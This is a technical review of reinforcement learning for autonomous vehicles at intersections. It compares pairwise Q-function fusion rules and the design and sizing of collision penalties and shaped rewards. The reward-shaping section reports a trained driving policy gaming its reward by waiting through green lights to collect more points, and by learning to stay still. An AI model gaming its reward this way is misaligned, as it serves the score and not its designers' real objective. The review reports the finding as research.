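Straight-line forecasts are unreliable when a vehicle turns across oncoming traffic, which is where these rewards matter most. Suppose the ego vehicle begins a left turn at 5 m/s, and an oncoming car is 28 m away in the next lane at 10 m/s. A straight-line forecast has the two passing 3.5 m apart, so the penalty is 0. But if the ego vehicle follows a curve with a radius of 10 m, it will enter the oncoming lane in under two seconds, and the other car will have reached the same place. By the time the ego vehicle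 has turned far enough for the forecast to show a crash, it is too late for waiting to help. On a bend, the forecast can make the opposite error. It extends an oncoming car's path straight into the ego vehicle's lane, so a harmless encounter looks like a head-on collision.

A forecast along the planned paths accounts for the geometry, provided the car knows where the other driver is going, but it doesn't account for acceleration. A car standing 5 m from the conflict zone has no time-to-collision, yet if it pulls away at 2 m/s² it arrives in 2.2 seconds. The worst-case reward covers this case, but it treats every stationary driver as about to accelerate suddenly.

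Li and Czarnecki set the reward to 0 where the estimate is poor, so that the car doesn't learn to avoid things that are not dangerous. In those cases, however, the car has little but actual collisions to learn from. If the estimate is poorest in turns, as seems likely for a simple formula, the car gets no estimate-based reward in the manoeuvre where it would help most.

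## Combining the pairs when many vehicles are present

A pairwise reward covers only one surrounding vehicle, but the ego vehicle must choose a single action for all of them. Braking for a van ahead, for example, may be the wrong response to a taxi behind. Li and Czarnecki train a Q-function for each pair, ignoring all other vehicles, and then combine the Q-values into one score per action. The function that combines them, such as a sum or a minimum, is called the fusion rule.

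### One learning problem per vehicle

For surrounding vehicle $i$, the small problem has the state $(s_e, s_i)$, the usual nine actions and the pairwise reward $r_i$. Each training sample moves the network's estimate towards the target

$$r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q\big((s'_e, s'_i), a'\big).$$

The maximum selects the action that would be best if the ego vehicle and vehicle $i$ were the only vehicles on the road, and this choice causes most of the difficulties with combining pairs.

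A pair's episode ends when there is a crash or when vehicle $i$ leaves the scene. For example, if vehicle $i$ is a bus that turns off, that pair's episode ends while the other pairs' episodes continue. Up to 32 episodes run at once.

The pairs all have the same variables, actions and reward, so a single network can learn them all. It has four layers of 64 units, and the program runs it once for each surrounding vehicle. In the crossing with cars A and B, one step of gentle braking produces two samples. The sample for car A has a reward of −1, because a crash is still forecast, and the sample for car B has a reward of 0. Both samples adjust the same weights, so what the network learns from car A applies to any later car in the same position relative to the ego vehicle.

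The ego vehicle braked because of car A and would have had no reason to brake for car B alone. The sample is still useful for the pair with car B, because the target depends on the best next action for that pair rather than on what the ego vehicle actually does next.

Li and Czarnecki compared this network with one that learned a single safety Q-function for the whole scene. The pairwise network reached a good policy within 500,000 training steps, while the other took 3 million. In the final test, it had collisions in 3.6 percent of episodes, compared with 10.9 percent for the other. Each training step took longer because the program had to compute 32 extra targets, so a stretch of training that took 14 minutes without the pairs took 26 minutes with them. Overall, the pairwise network needed about a third of the computing time, and running the 32 calculations in parallel could reduce this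 further.

### The order of the vehicles

The program stores the surrounding vehicles in a list, and their order in the list has no meaning. Swapping two of them leaves the scene unchanged, so it should leave the Q-function unchanged too:

$$Q\big((s_e, \ldots, s_i, \ldots, s_j, \ldots), a\big) = Q\big((s_e, \ldots, s_j, \ldots, s_i, \ldots), a\big).$$

An ordinary network lacks this property because it has separate weights for each place in the list. It could learn to brake for a van listed in place 3 and still drive into the same van listed in place 17. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ ways to order 32 vehicles, far too many to cover by training on shuffled lists.

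Li and Czarnecki design both networks so that the order of the vehicles doesn't affect the output. In the whole-scene network, every vehicle's data goes through the same four layers, which turn it into 64 numbers called features. The network adds up the features across all the vehicles, which gives the same totals in any order, and passes the totals through two further layers. In the pairwise network, the fusion rule takes a minimum, which doesn't depend on order either. Since both networks have this property, it can't explain the sixfold saving in training steps, which most likely comes from the pairwise rewards and the minimum.

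### Extra inputs or a direct answer

Li and Czarnecki describe two ways to use the pairwise Q-functions. In the more ambitious design, their outputs are extra inputs to a Q-function for the whole scene. With 32 vehicles and nine actions, that network receives 288 pairwise values in addition to the raw state. One of these values already encodes the danger of braking because of the taxi, so the network does not have to infer it from positions and speeds. The network can also learn when the pairwise values are misleading, for example when two vehicles box the ego vehicle in.

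The simpler design has no network for the whole scene. The score of an action is its lowest pairwise value:

$$Q(s,a) = \min_i Q\big((s_e, s_i), a\big).$$

Taking the minimum over the pairs requires no trained weights. It also makes a decision easy to inspect, because an engineer can look up which vehicle had the lowest value.

In their conclusion, Li and Czarnecki credit their results to pairwise Q-functions used as extra inputs, but the model they trained and tested used only the minimum. Their experiment is therefore evidence for the simpler design and does not show whether a whole-scene network with the extra inputs would do better.

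### Sum or minimum

Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a crossing, with one car crossing ahead of it and another following close behind. If the ego vehicle brakes, it will miss the car ahead, but the car behind will probably hit it. If it accelerates, it will get away from the car behind but probably hit the car ahead. Holding its speed carries a moderate risk of collision with either car. The scores below use invented pairwise values.

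| Action | Car ahead | Car behind | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Accelerate | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Hold speed | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

A car that maximizes the sum will brake, because braking has the highest sum (−0.8), whereas one that maximizes the minimum will hold its speed, which has the highest minimum (−0.5).

Which is better depends on how likely the two crashes are to happen together, which the table doesn't show. Read each value as the probability of a crash with a minus sign. Braking then has an 80 percent chance of a crash, always from behind. Holding speed has a 50 percent chance of a crash with each car, so the chance of at least one crash ranges from 50 percent if the two always happen together, through 75 percent if they are independent, to 100 percent if exactly one of them always happens. Holding speed is the better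 choice only if there is more than a 20 percent chance that both would happen. The sum gives the most pessimistic answer in that range, and the minimum gives the most optimistic.

The gap between the sum and the minimum grows with the number of vehicles. Suppose one action has a 30 percent chance of a crash with one vehicle and no other risk, while another has a 5 percent chance of a crash with each of ten vehicles. If the ten risks are independent, the second action leads to a crash about 40 percent of the time. The sum correctly ranks the second action lower, at −0.5 against −0.3, but the minimum ranks it higher, at −0.05 against −0.3, because it counts only one of the ten vehicles.

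The sum has the opposite weakness. It gives a road user in a safe place the same weight as one in a dangerous place, as Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*. Small errors in the values of 30 harmless vehicles can then outweigh the value of the one vehicle that poses a danger.

### Earlier uses in aircraft

Adding up separate Q-functions is an older idea. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split a learner into several subagents, each with its own reward and its own Q-function. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Russell and Zimdars argue that this works better than having each subagent recommend an action.

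For example, when a car is between two others, its best action is to brake if only the car ahead is considered, and to accelerate if only the car behind is considered. An arbitrator that received only those two recommendations would never evaluate holding speed, which may be the safest action available.

In *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011; journal version 2012), Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested several ways of reusing the solution for avoiding one aircraft when more than one is a threat. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of collision, could already compute the best way to avoid a single aircraft, but it did not scale to several. Avoiding one aircraft can also create a conflict with another.

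The method is now part of an international standard. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how two generations of equipment handle several intruders. The older system, TCAS, finds the best manoeuvre for each intruder in isolation. If these manoeuvres agree on direction, it issues the strongest one, and if they conflict, it uses hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up a value for every manoeuvre against every intruder, takes each manoeuvre's minimum over the intruders, and picks the manoeuvre with the highest minimum. Li and Czarnecki use the same rule for cars.

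Katz and colleagues illustrate the rule with an aircraft that has one intruder on its left and another equally far away on its right. Turning either way could be equally bad, so ACAS X picks no manoeuvre. If the intruder on the left is further away, the aircraft turns left. In *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, Asmar (2013) tested two variants of this kind of fusion in simulation. His test sets included 2.29 million encounters between one equipped aircraft and two without an avoidance system, and he concluded that the new logic was safer than TCAS.

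The aircraft precedent is encouraging, but avoiding collisions in the air is an easier problem. Katz and colleagues note that most encounters in the air involve a single intruder, so the fusion rule rarely has much effect, whereas at a busy intersection it affects almost every decision. Equipped aircraft also exchange messages such as "Do Not Climb" to avoid dodging in the same direction, and drivers have no equally reliable way to coordinate.

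### Why the minimum is optimistic

Under two conditions, taking the minimum over the pairs never scores an action too low and often scores it too high, so the rule is less cautious than its focus on the worst case suggests.

The first condition is that the probabilities for a pair's next state depend only on $s_e$, $s_i$ and the action, not on other vehicles. The second condition is that a collision with one vehicle does not prevent later penalties for the others.

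Let $r$ be the safety reward for the whole scene. In Li and Czarnecki's design it is −1 if any pair incurs a penalty and 0 otherwise, so $r \le r_i$ for every vehicle $i$. Now take any policy $\pi$ for the whole scene. Its value satisfies

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right] \le Q_i^*\big((s_e,s_i),a\big).$$

The first inequality holds because the scene's reward is never higher than the pair's. The second holds because $Q_i^*$ is the value of the best possible way to avoid vehicle $i$, and $\pi$ is only one way of driving. Information about the other vehicles cannot help $\pi$ do better against vehicle $i$, because under the first condition they have no influence on that pair. The argument works for every policy, including the best one, and for every vehicle, so

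$$Q^*(s,a) \le \min_i Q_i^*\big((s_e,s_i),a\big).$$

Adding vehicles to a scene can only make it more dangerous, so the true value can't exceed the value for any single pair.

The minimum of the pairwise values can be much higher than the true value. Suppose the ego vehicle holds its speed for one more second, after which the car behind will hit it if it brakes, and it will hit the car ahead if it does anything else. Holding speed would be harmless with only the car ahead present, because the ego vehicle could brake a second later, and with only the car behind, because it could accelerate. Both pairwise values are therefore 0, and so is their minimum. With both cars present, a crash is certain one step later, so the true value is −0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9.

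The sum is also 0, so using it instead would not help. The error comes from the pairwise values, which together assume that the ego vehicle brakes and accelerates at the same moment. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyses this error for sums. When each learner assumes its own best next action, the total contains a sum of maximums where it should contain the maximum of a sum, and the sum of maximums is always at least as large.

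In their example, a learner can collect one of two rewards or stay where it is, and collecting either one ends the task. If both rewards are 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, collecting one is worth 1. Staying put appears to be worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each subagent's estimate assumes that its own reward will be collected at the next step. The learner therefore stays where it is forever and collects nothing.

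Russell and Zimdars had already solved the problem with summing the subagents' values by training each subagent with an algorithm called Sarsa. The Sarsa target uses the action that the arbitrator actually chooses next, instead of the maximum over next actions. All the subagents then evaluate the same policy, and the combined policy is globally optimal, unlike the one that results from training each subagent with ordinary Q-learning.

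This remedy has a drawback for pairs of vehicles, because the arbitrator's next action depends on all the vehicles and a pairwise network receives data on only one of them. When the ego vehicle brakes for a third car, nothing in the network's inputs explains the braking. Laroche and colleagues show that this kind of learning has the right values as its target but may not converge to them when the subagents have only part of the state. Q-learning for each pair can converge to a fixed target, at least when the pair's motion depends on nothing else, but that target is too optimistic.

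Even with Sarsa, the minimum would remain too high. If holding speed leads to a crash with the car ahead half the time and with the car behind the other half, every attempt ends in a crash and the true value is −1. But each pairwise value is −0.5, so the minimum is also −0.5.

The two conditions do not hold exactly in Li and Czarnecki's simulator. The other cars follow a driver model that reacts to traffic, so third vehicles matter. A collision also ends the episode for the whole scene, which can break the bound because each step of a near miss gives a reward of −1. Suppose the ego vehicle faces three unavoidable steps of near miss with one car. With a discount factor of 0.9, that pair's value is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. If a second car hits the ego vehicle at the first step, the episode ends with a scene total of −1, which is higher than the pair's value. A reward that penalises only crashes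 avoids this problem, because an earlier crash always lowers the total at least as much as a later one.

### Why it can still be too cautious

In their 2019 paper, Bouton and colleagues used the minimum for both the Q-function and the safety estimates in their action mask. They warn that the minimum could be "overly conservative in crowded environments", which seems to contradict the result that it is optimistic.

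The bound applies to the size of the scores, but the car's caution depends on which action scores highest. If the minimum overrates waiting by more than it overrates going, the car will wait too often.

A steady stream of traffic has this effect. Suppose cars pass two seconds apart, and the ego vehicle can either go or wait two seconds. Getting across takes three seconds and earns a reward of 1, a crash costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.99 per second. If the ego vehicle goes, there is a 3 percent chance that the next car hits it one second later. The value of going is

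$$0.97 \times 0.99^3 - 0.03 \times 0.99 \approx 0.91.$$

If the ego vehicle waits, that car passes and the next one is then just as close. If this second car were the only one, the ego vehicle could wait another two seconds and cross an empty road, which is worth $0.99^7$, or about 0.93. No other car gives waiting a lower value, so the minimum for waiting is 0.93, and the ego vehicle waits. Two seconds later it faces the same choice and waits again, so it never gets across.

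The true value of waiting is at most $0.99^2 \times 0.91$, or about 0.89, because the next gap is no better than this one. Both scores are therefore at or above the true values, as the bound requires. The car is too cautious because each pairwise value is calculated as if the road will be empty once one vehicle has passed, which overstates the value of waiting.

A real system departs from the assumptions in two ways that also cause excessive caution. One is that a pair leaves out whatever the other driver is reacting to. If an oncoming car is about to stop for a pedestrian, the ego vehicle can safely turn in front of it, but the pairwise value also averages in cases where the car doesn't stop, so it overestimates the danger of the turn.

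The other reason is error in the learned values. If 32 vehicles are equally harmless but each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest estimate will be about 0.1 too low on average. The more vehicles there are, the more likely it is that at least one looks dangerous by mistake.

Bouton and colleagues capture some of these reactions because their basic scene includes a pedestrian and an obstacle as well as the two cars, so their network can learn that a car will yield to a pedestrian. The program then takes the minimum over every combination. With five cars, four pedestrians and one obstacle, it evaluates 20 combinations. They also add an imaginary car and pedestrian to each scene, in case someone is out of view. The program makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and with one pedestrian present it could not keep up with more than seven cars. They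 suggest that larger basic scenes would reduce the excess caution, but each road user added to the basic scene multiplies the number of combinations and makes the basic problem harder to solve.

### Learning a correction

Bouton, Julian and colleagues tried another way to repair the fused values. They keep the pairwise solution and train a second network to predict its error:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \min_i Q_i(s_i,a) + \delta(s,a;\theta).$$

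The correction $\delta$ depends on the whole scene. The pairwise networks stay fixed while the program adjusts $\theta$ with the usual Q-learning target. If the fused values were already right, the correction would only have to learn to output zero, which is much easier than learning to drive from scratch. The idea comes from engineering design, where a simulation that needs little compute, plus a learned correction, can often replace one that needs much more.

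The test simulates a car approaching a crosswalk, with an obstacle hiding part of the scene. Each pair consists of the car and one pedestrian. There are up to ten pedestrians, who walk at about 1 m/s with random changes of speed and do not react to the car. The reward is 1 for getting past the crosswalk, −1 for a collision and 0 for taking longer than 20 seconds.

Every method trained on one million samples. An ordinary deep Q-network used all of them on the full problem with ten pedestrians. The corrected methods used half on the problem with one pedestrian and half to learn the correction. The team trained many versions of each method with different settings and ran each version 1,000 times. The table shows the average crossing time of each method's fastest version that had no collisions.

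| Method | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 10.70 s | not applicable |
| Sum | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Minimum | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |

Even without a correction, both fusion rules, the minimum and the sum, made the car faster than the full network did, although their pairwise networks had never trained with more than one pedestrian. The full network had the same training budget but learned its harder problem poorly. The correction then cut the time by 1.27 seconds for the minimum but only 0.22 seconds for the sum.

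The minimum was also faster than the sum at the same level of safety, despite its reputation for caution. One likely reason is that the sum still counts pedestrians who are already out of the way. Maps of the learned policies show that with either fusion rule alone, the car brakes in some places beyond the crosswalk, where there is nothing left to avoid. The correction eliminated that braking for the minimum. Bouton, Julian and colleagues note that the action values there are very close together, so a small error is enough to change the choice of action.

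These results are good evidence that pairwise values are a useful starting point, but they probably overstate every method's performance a little. The team picked each method's fastest collision-free version using the same 1,000 runs that supplied its crossing time, so some of those versions may have been lucky. The pedestrians also suit the method unusually well because they ignore the car and each other, which makes each pair's motion independent of everyone else. At an intersection where many drivers react to each other, the fused values would be less accurate and the correction would have more to learn.

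The correction network also takes a fixed list of ten pedestrians as input, so unlike the pairs, it is not guaranteed to give the same output when two pedestrians swap places in the list. An engineer could restore this guarantee by adding up features, as Li and Czarnecki do in their whole-scene network.

### Networks that weigh the vehicles

Other designs replace the separate pairwise values with one network that learns how much each vehicle matters, usually through soft attention. The network computes a weight for each vehicle, multiplies that vehicle's features by the weight, and adds up the results. It then produces one decision for the whole scene. The weights can change with the situation, so in principle the network can give less weight to an oncoming car that is waiting for a pedestrian.

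However, the attention weights are harder to interpret than pairwise values. A weight of 0.6 on a van means that the van's features contribute heavily to the decision, but an engineer can't tell from it whether braking or accelerating is safer with respect to the van. Li, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation*, also warn that soft attention can give small weights to important road users and large weights to irrelevant ones, especially in dense traffic.

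Their own design is a graph neural network for a left turn from a stop sign. Each road user is a node, and the links between nodes represent relations. The network applies the same function to the two road users at either end of each link, then combines the results in a way that does not depend on their order. The network therefore still processes pairs, including pairs that don't involve the ego vehicle, such as a car and the pedestrian it is waiting for. A strict pairwise Q-function does not take those relations into account. But the pairs in the graph are used only in intermediate calculations and have no rewards or Q-functions of their own.

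To make the decisions easier to follow, Li, Isele and colleagues compute an interactivity score for each surrounding road user. The score is the difference between two predictions of that road user's path, one with the ego vehicle present and one without it. A separate model, trained on traffic without the ego vehicle, makes the second prediction. A driver who would slow down to let the ego vehicle turn has a high score, while a driver who is already stopping for a pedestrian has a low one. During training, the program gives more weight to prediction errors for road users with high scores.

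The team reports fewer collisions and more completed turns than with the methods it compared against. The interactivity score measures influence, though, which is different from danger. A driver who speeds through the intersection without noticing the ego vehicle would follow the same path whether or not it was there, so that driver's score would be close to zero. A pairwise Q-function would still give a very low value to pulling out in front of that driver.

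## Choosing the size of the collision penalty

The simplest way to reward a car for getting across as well as for avoiding collisions is to add up one term per objective:

$$r = w_{\text{progress}}\,\Delta d - w_{\text{comfort}}\, j - w_{\text{crash}}\, c$$

Here $\Delta d$ is the progress along the route in metres, $j$ measures harsh braking and steering, and $c$ is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weights determine how much of one term offsets another. If a metre of progress adds 1 point and a crash subtracts 100, then 100 m of extra progress makes up for a crash. Doubling every weight doesn't change which policy scores best, because the ratios between the weights stay the same.

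The ratio of the collision penalty to other reward terms can end up far from what a designer would choose on reflection. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward from the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator. That reward adds 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst possible crash therefore subtracts only as much as 0.02 mm of progress adds. A crash also ends the episode, and almost all of the penalty comes from losing the reward the car would have received on the rest of the route.

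### Two checks on the weights

Knox and colleagues test a reward by summing it over whole trips without discounting. They compare the totals for a trip that reaches its destination ($G_{\text{success}}$), a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway ($G_{\text{crash}}$), and a car that stays parked ($G_{\text{parked}}$). Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, so the first check is whether $G_{\text{crash}} < G_{\text{parked}}$.

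The second check finds the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score the same. If a trip succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, the two are level when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\, G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\, G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at break-even:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}.$$

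A successful trip covers the full trip length $L$ and a crash covers half of it, so the break-even distance per crash is

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L.$$

In the crosswalk test of Bouton, Julian and colleagues, the reward was 1 for a success, −1 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, so the formula gives one success per crash, or one crash per 1.5 trip lengths. A policy that crashes on 49 percent of its trips therefore still scores higher than one that stays parked.

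If a successful trip is worth 1, staying parked 0 and a crash $-C$, driving and staying parked have equal expected reward when the vehicle averages $(C + \tfrac{1}{2})L$ of driving per crash, where $L$ is the trip length. Setting this break-even distance to at least 500,000 km requires a penalty of about 500,000 for trips of 1 km. A training episode at an intersection may cover only 50 m, which raises the required penalty to about 10 million.

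The right safety standard is debatable. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers, but as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every reward term in money, which would at least let people debate the weights in public. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $10 to its passenger (an invented figure), the penalty for a crash that kills one person should be 1.16 million times the reward for a successful trip.

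Rewards designed for intersections fall far short of this. The 2018 reward from Isele and colleagues, which Knox and colleagues also list, gave 1 for crossing and −10 for a collision, and subtracted 0.01 for each 0.2-second step. The table compares this reward with two from earlier sections. The comparison assumes that Isele and colleagues' car needs ten seconds to cross and that a parked car runs out of time after 20 seconds.

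| Reward | Success | Parked | Crash halfway | Break-even, in crossings per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouton, Julian and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 150 | −150 | −350 | 1.2 |
| Isele and colleagues | 0.5 | −1 | −10.25 | 6.7 |

Under Liu and colleagues' reward function, a car that crashes on 59 percent of its crossings scores better than one that never moves. The collision penalty is more than twice the reward for success, but running out of time also carries a penalty of 150.

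### What published rewards ask for

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of the reward functions in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the total reward for a trip that crashed halfway with the total for staying parked. Seven of those nine gave the crashed trip the higher total.

The remaining two passed the first check and did badly on the second. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than the estimated record of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, which the team calculated by multiplying the crash rate of US drivers of that age by 37 for the effect of alcohol. That estimate is rough, as they acknowledge, but precision hardly matters here. Under the strictest of the nine, driving still scored better than parking at 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, and the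 team doesn't hold it to the standards of real roads.)

The weights mostly came from trial and error. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward said they had adjusted it by hand until the car drove acceptably. This method fits the weights to one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training, so a weight that looked right after a day of training may have a different effect after a week.

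A reward that fails these checks can still produce a car that avoids crashes. If some policy is both quick and free of crashes, it scores highest whatever the size of the penalty. The size matters when the car has to give something up for safety. Suppose waiting for the next gap in traffic loses 0.02 points for delay, and going now carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a crash. Waiting scores better only if the penalty is more than about 20. Such choices are common at intersections, so the checks seem more relevant there than on an empty road.

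### Reward shaping and its risks

Besides penalising crashes, many designers reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping of this kind in at least 13 of the 19 publications. Li and Czarnecki's paper is one of the 13 because its reward penalises the car for hesitating at a stop sign when it has the right of way.

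Reward shaping can encourage the wrong behavior. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined eight shaped rewards in detail, and none explicitly separated the true objective from the hints added to guide learning.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a loophole in a popular shaped reward for CARLA. The reward gave the car points at every step for being close to the ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green, so the car sometimes learned to sit through the green light and collect more points during the next red one. In many training runs, the car eventually stopped doing this, but the trained cars still slowed down when approaching a green light.

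The same reward also failed when the team increased the mini-batch size, the number of samples averaged for each update of the network. The driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction, fell from 34 to 2. On many routes the car had learned to stay still, which still earned reward for good position and heading.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced it with a reward that gives points only for completing the route, 100 in all. Lesser faults such as speeding reduce the points earned, and a collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 more point. Training with this reward and the larger mini-batch produced a score of 38. After further changes and 300 million training samples, the score reached 64.

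The new reward does as badly as the old ones on Knox and colleagues' first check, because a car that crashes halfway collects 50 − 1 = 49 points while a parked car collects none. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small on purpose. An untrained car crashes almost whenever it moves, so with a large penalty it would learn not to start. Their result is good evidence for simple rewards over elaborate ones, but it provides little evidence about whether a penalty of 1 is enough for a real road.

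Shaping can also be harmless if it follows a known recipe. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can pick any function $\Phi$ of the state and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ without changing which policies are best. Over a whole trip the terms cancel in sequence and leave only the starting value, provided that $\Phi$ is zero at the end, and the starting value is the same for every policy. To apply this to near misses, an engineer could make $\Phi$ lower when time-to-collision is shorter. The car would then lose points as danger built up and get them back as it passed.

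No later reward offsets Li and Czarnecki's near-miss penalty, so the penalty does change which policy is best. This may be what an engineer wants, since near misses frighten passengers. But the penalty is then part of the objective, so the engineer has to choose its weight deliberately, as with every other term in the sum.

### Why a large penalty is hard to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argue in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that setting the penalty to 500,000 and training as before will not work.

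They consider a reward that totals $-r$ for a trip with an accident and something between −1 and 1 for any other trip. If accidents happen with probability $p$, they lower the average return by $pr$. When $pr$ is small, a reckless policy that completes a few more manoeuvres can score higher than a careful one. To hold the accident rate down to $p$, the penalty must therefore be much larger than $1/p$. (Knox and colleagues' break-even falls almost exactly at $1/p$, because a penalty of 500,000 balances one crash in 500,000 trips.)

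However, a large penalty makes the return vary wildly from trip to trip. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that

$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \ge pr^2 - \big(pr + (1-p)\big)^2 \approx pr^2,$$

where the approximation holds for $r \ge 1/p$. Suppose that $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and the penalty is 100,000, ten times $1/p$. The variance is then about $10^{-4} \times 10^{10} = 10^6$, and the standard deviation is 1,000. Averaging over $n$ trips divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so estimating the mean return to within 0.1 takes

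$$n = \left(\frac{1000}{0.1}\right)^2 = 100 \text{ million trips.}$$

This means that a learner hardly ever gets an accurate estimate of the average reward from a batch of 1,000 trips. If every trip without a crash earns 1, the true average is about −9. About nine batches in ten contain no crash and have an average of 1, which makes the policy look perfect. Most of the others contain one crash and have an average of about −99, so the policy looks far worse than it is.

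The paper's target is an accident probability of one in a billion. With the penalty again at ten times $1/p$, the same accuracy takes 10 trillion trips. Whatever the penalty, a learner must sample $1/p$ trips on average before it encounters an accident.

A standard way to reduce this kind of noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, from each trip's return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the program would have to estimate the baseline from the same wildly varying returns. They conclude that safety should come from hard constraints outside the learned part of the system.

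The argument is strongest against methods that score each trip as a whole. A Q-function estimates values at each step of the trip. Half a second before impact, a 1 in 10,000 crash has become almost certain, so the learner can attach the penalty to that situation and pass it back to earlier ones through the Bellman equation. This probably reduces the variance a good deal, but training still has to include crashes, and the learned values still have to distinguish a tiny risk from none.

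### Making crashes less rare in training

Penalizing near misses is one way to reduce the number of trips needed. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every crash, each near miss carries a penalty of 1,000, and a crash adds no further penalty. The average penalty per trip is the same as before, but penalties now occur on 1 trip in 100. The standard deviation falls from 1,000 to 100, and the number of trips needed falls from 100 million to 1 million.

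That saving depends on the ratio staying at 100 to 1 as the car learns. Training the car to reduce near misses may well teach it behavior that leaves crashes as common as before, such as tailgating at matched speed, which incurs no time-to-collision penalty. Keeping a separate crash penalty guards against this, but it puts the rare and noisy term back in the sum.

Another possibility is to raise the penalty during training, which Knox and colleagues propose in reply to the objection that a realistic penalty would teach an untrained agent never to move. The penalty starts small, grows as the driving improves, and ends at its true value. This seems a sensible way to get the car moving, but it postpones the variance problem until the end of training. If the penalty stays at ten times $1/p$ while $p$ falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the standard deviation of the return rises from 100 to 1,000.

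A simulator can also produce dangerous scenes more often than real traffic does. If it makes crashes 100 times as common and the training program gives each one a hundredth of its usual weight, the number of trips needed again falls to about 1 million. Unlike near-miss penalties, this method leaves the objective unchanged. But the engineer needs to know how common each dangerous scene is in real traffic, and the method doesn't help with scenes that the simulator can't produce or that nobody thought to include.

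### Large-scale training with small penalties

Since 2025, several teams have tried training for much longer with self-play, in which copies of the same policy control most or all of the vehicles. *TerraZero* (2026) describes self-play as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic improves as the policy improves and nobody has to design harder situations by hand.

The largest published run is Gigaflow, by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple. Its policy drove 1.6 billion km in simulation in under ten days on eight graphics processors. The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. Reaching a goal or an intermediate waypoint adds 1 point, and a collision at speed $v$ (in m/s) subtracts $\alpha + 0.1v$ points. The program draws $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 3 for each driver and gives it to the network as an input. One network therefore learns a range of driving styles, and an engineer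 can make it drive cautiously after training by setting $\alpha$ to 3.

Random weights also put many reckless drivers on the simulated roads, which oversamples dangerous situations. In addition, up to 5 percent of the vehicles occasionally fail to see other traffic, and up to 10 percent brake sharply for no reason. The program then discards about 80 percent of the training samples, those whose outcome was close to what the network had predicted. Rare, surprising outcomes make up a larger share of the remaining samples, and training runs 2.3 times as fast.

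At 10 m/s, the largest collision penalty is 4. If each trip earns one point for reaching its goal and the minor terms are ignored, a policy breaks even at one crash per 4.5 trips. Yet in a long test with 50 cautious copies of the policy sharing the road, it averaged over 3 million km between incidents, counting both collisions and driving off the road. This is probably because safe driving reduces progress very little in this simulated traffic, so even a small penalty makes it the best policy.

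The figure of 3 million km comes from traffic in which every driver is a cautious copy of the same policy. Gigaflow's results among other drivers are also good, but they cover far less distance. In 44,097 scenes built from real recordings, where a simple driver model controlled the other cars, the policy had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nearly all to the other vehicles or to scenes that began with an overlap, and judge five avoidable and their own policy's fault. They describe each scene as covering less than 100 m, so the whole test was under 4,410 km, with at least one avoidable crash per 900 km or so. Those scenes are probably harder than ordinary driving, and the test was in any case too short to confirm a rate of one crash in 3 million km.

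Gigaflow's scale answers part of the variance argument. Its trillion simulated steps would fill over 800 million episodes of the maximum length, more than the 100 million trips in the example with a 1 in 10,000 risk. The 10 trillion trips for a risk of one in a billion are still about 12,000 times more than that. But Gigaflow mostly avoided the variance problem, because it never used a penalty far above $1/p$. Its results show that a small penalty can produce a very low crash rate in a favourable world, but not that the same weights would keep the rate low where caution sacrifices more reward.

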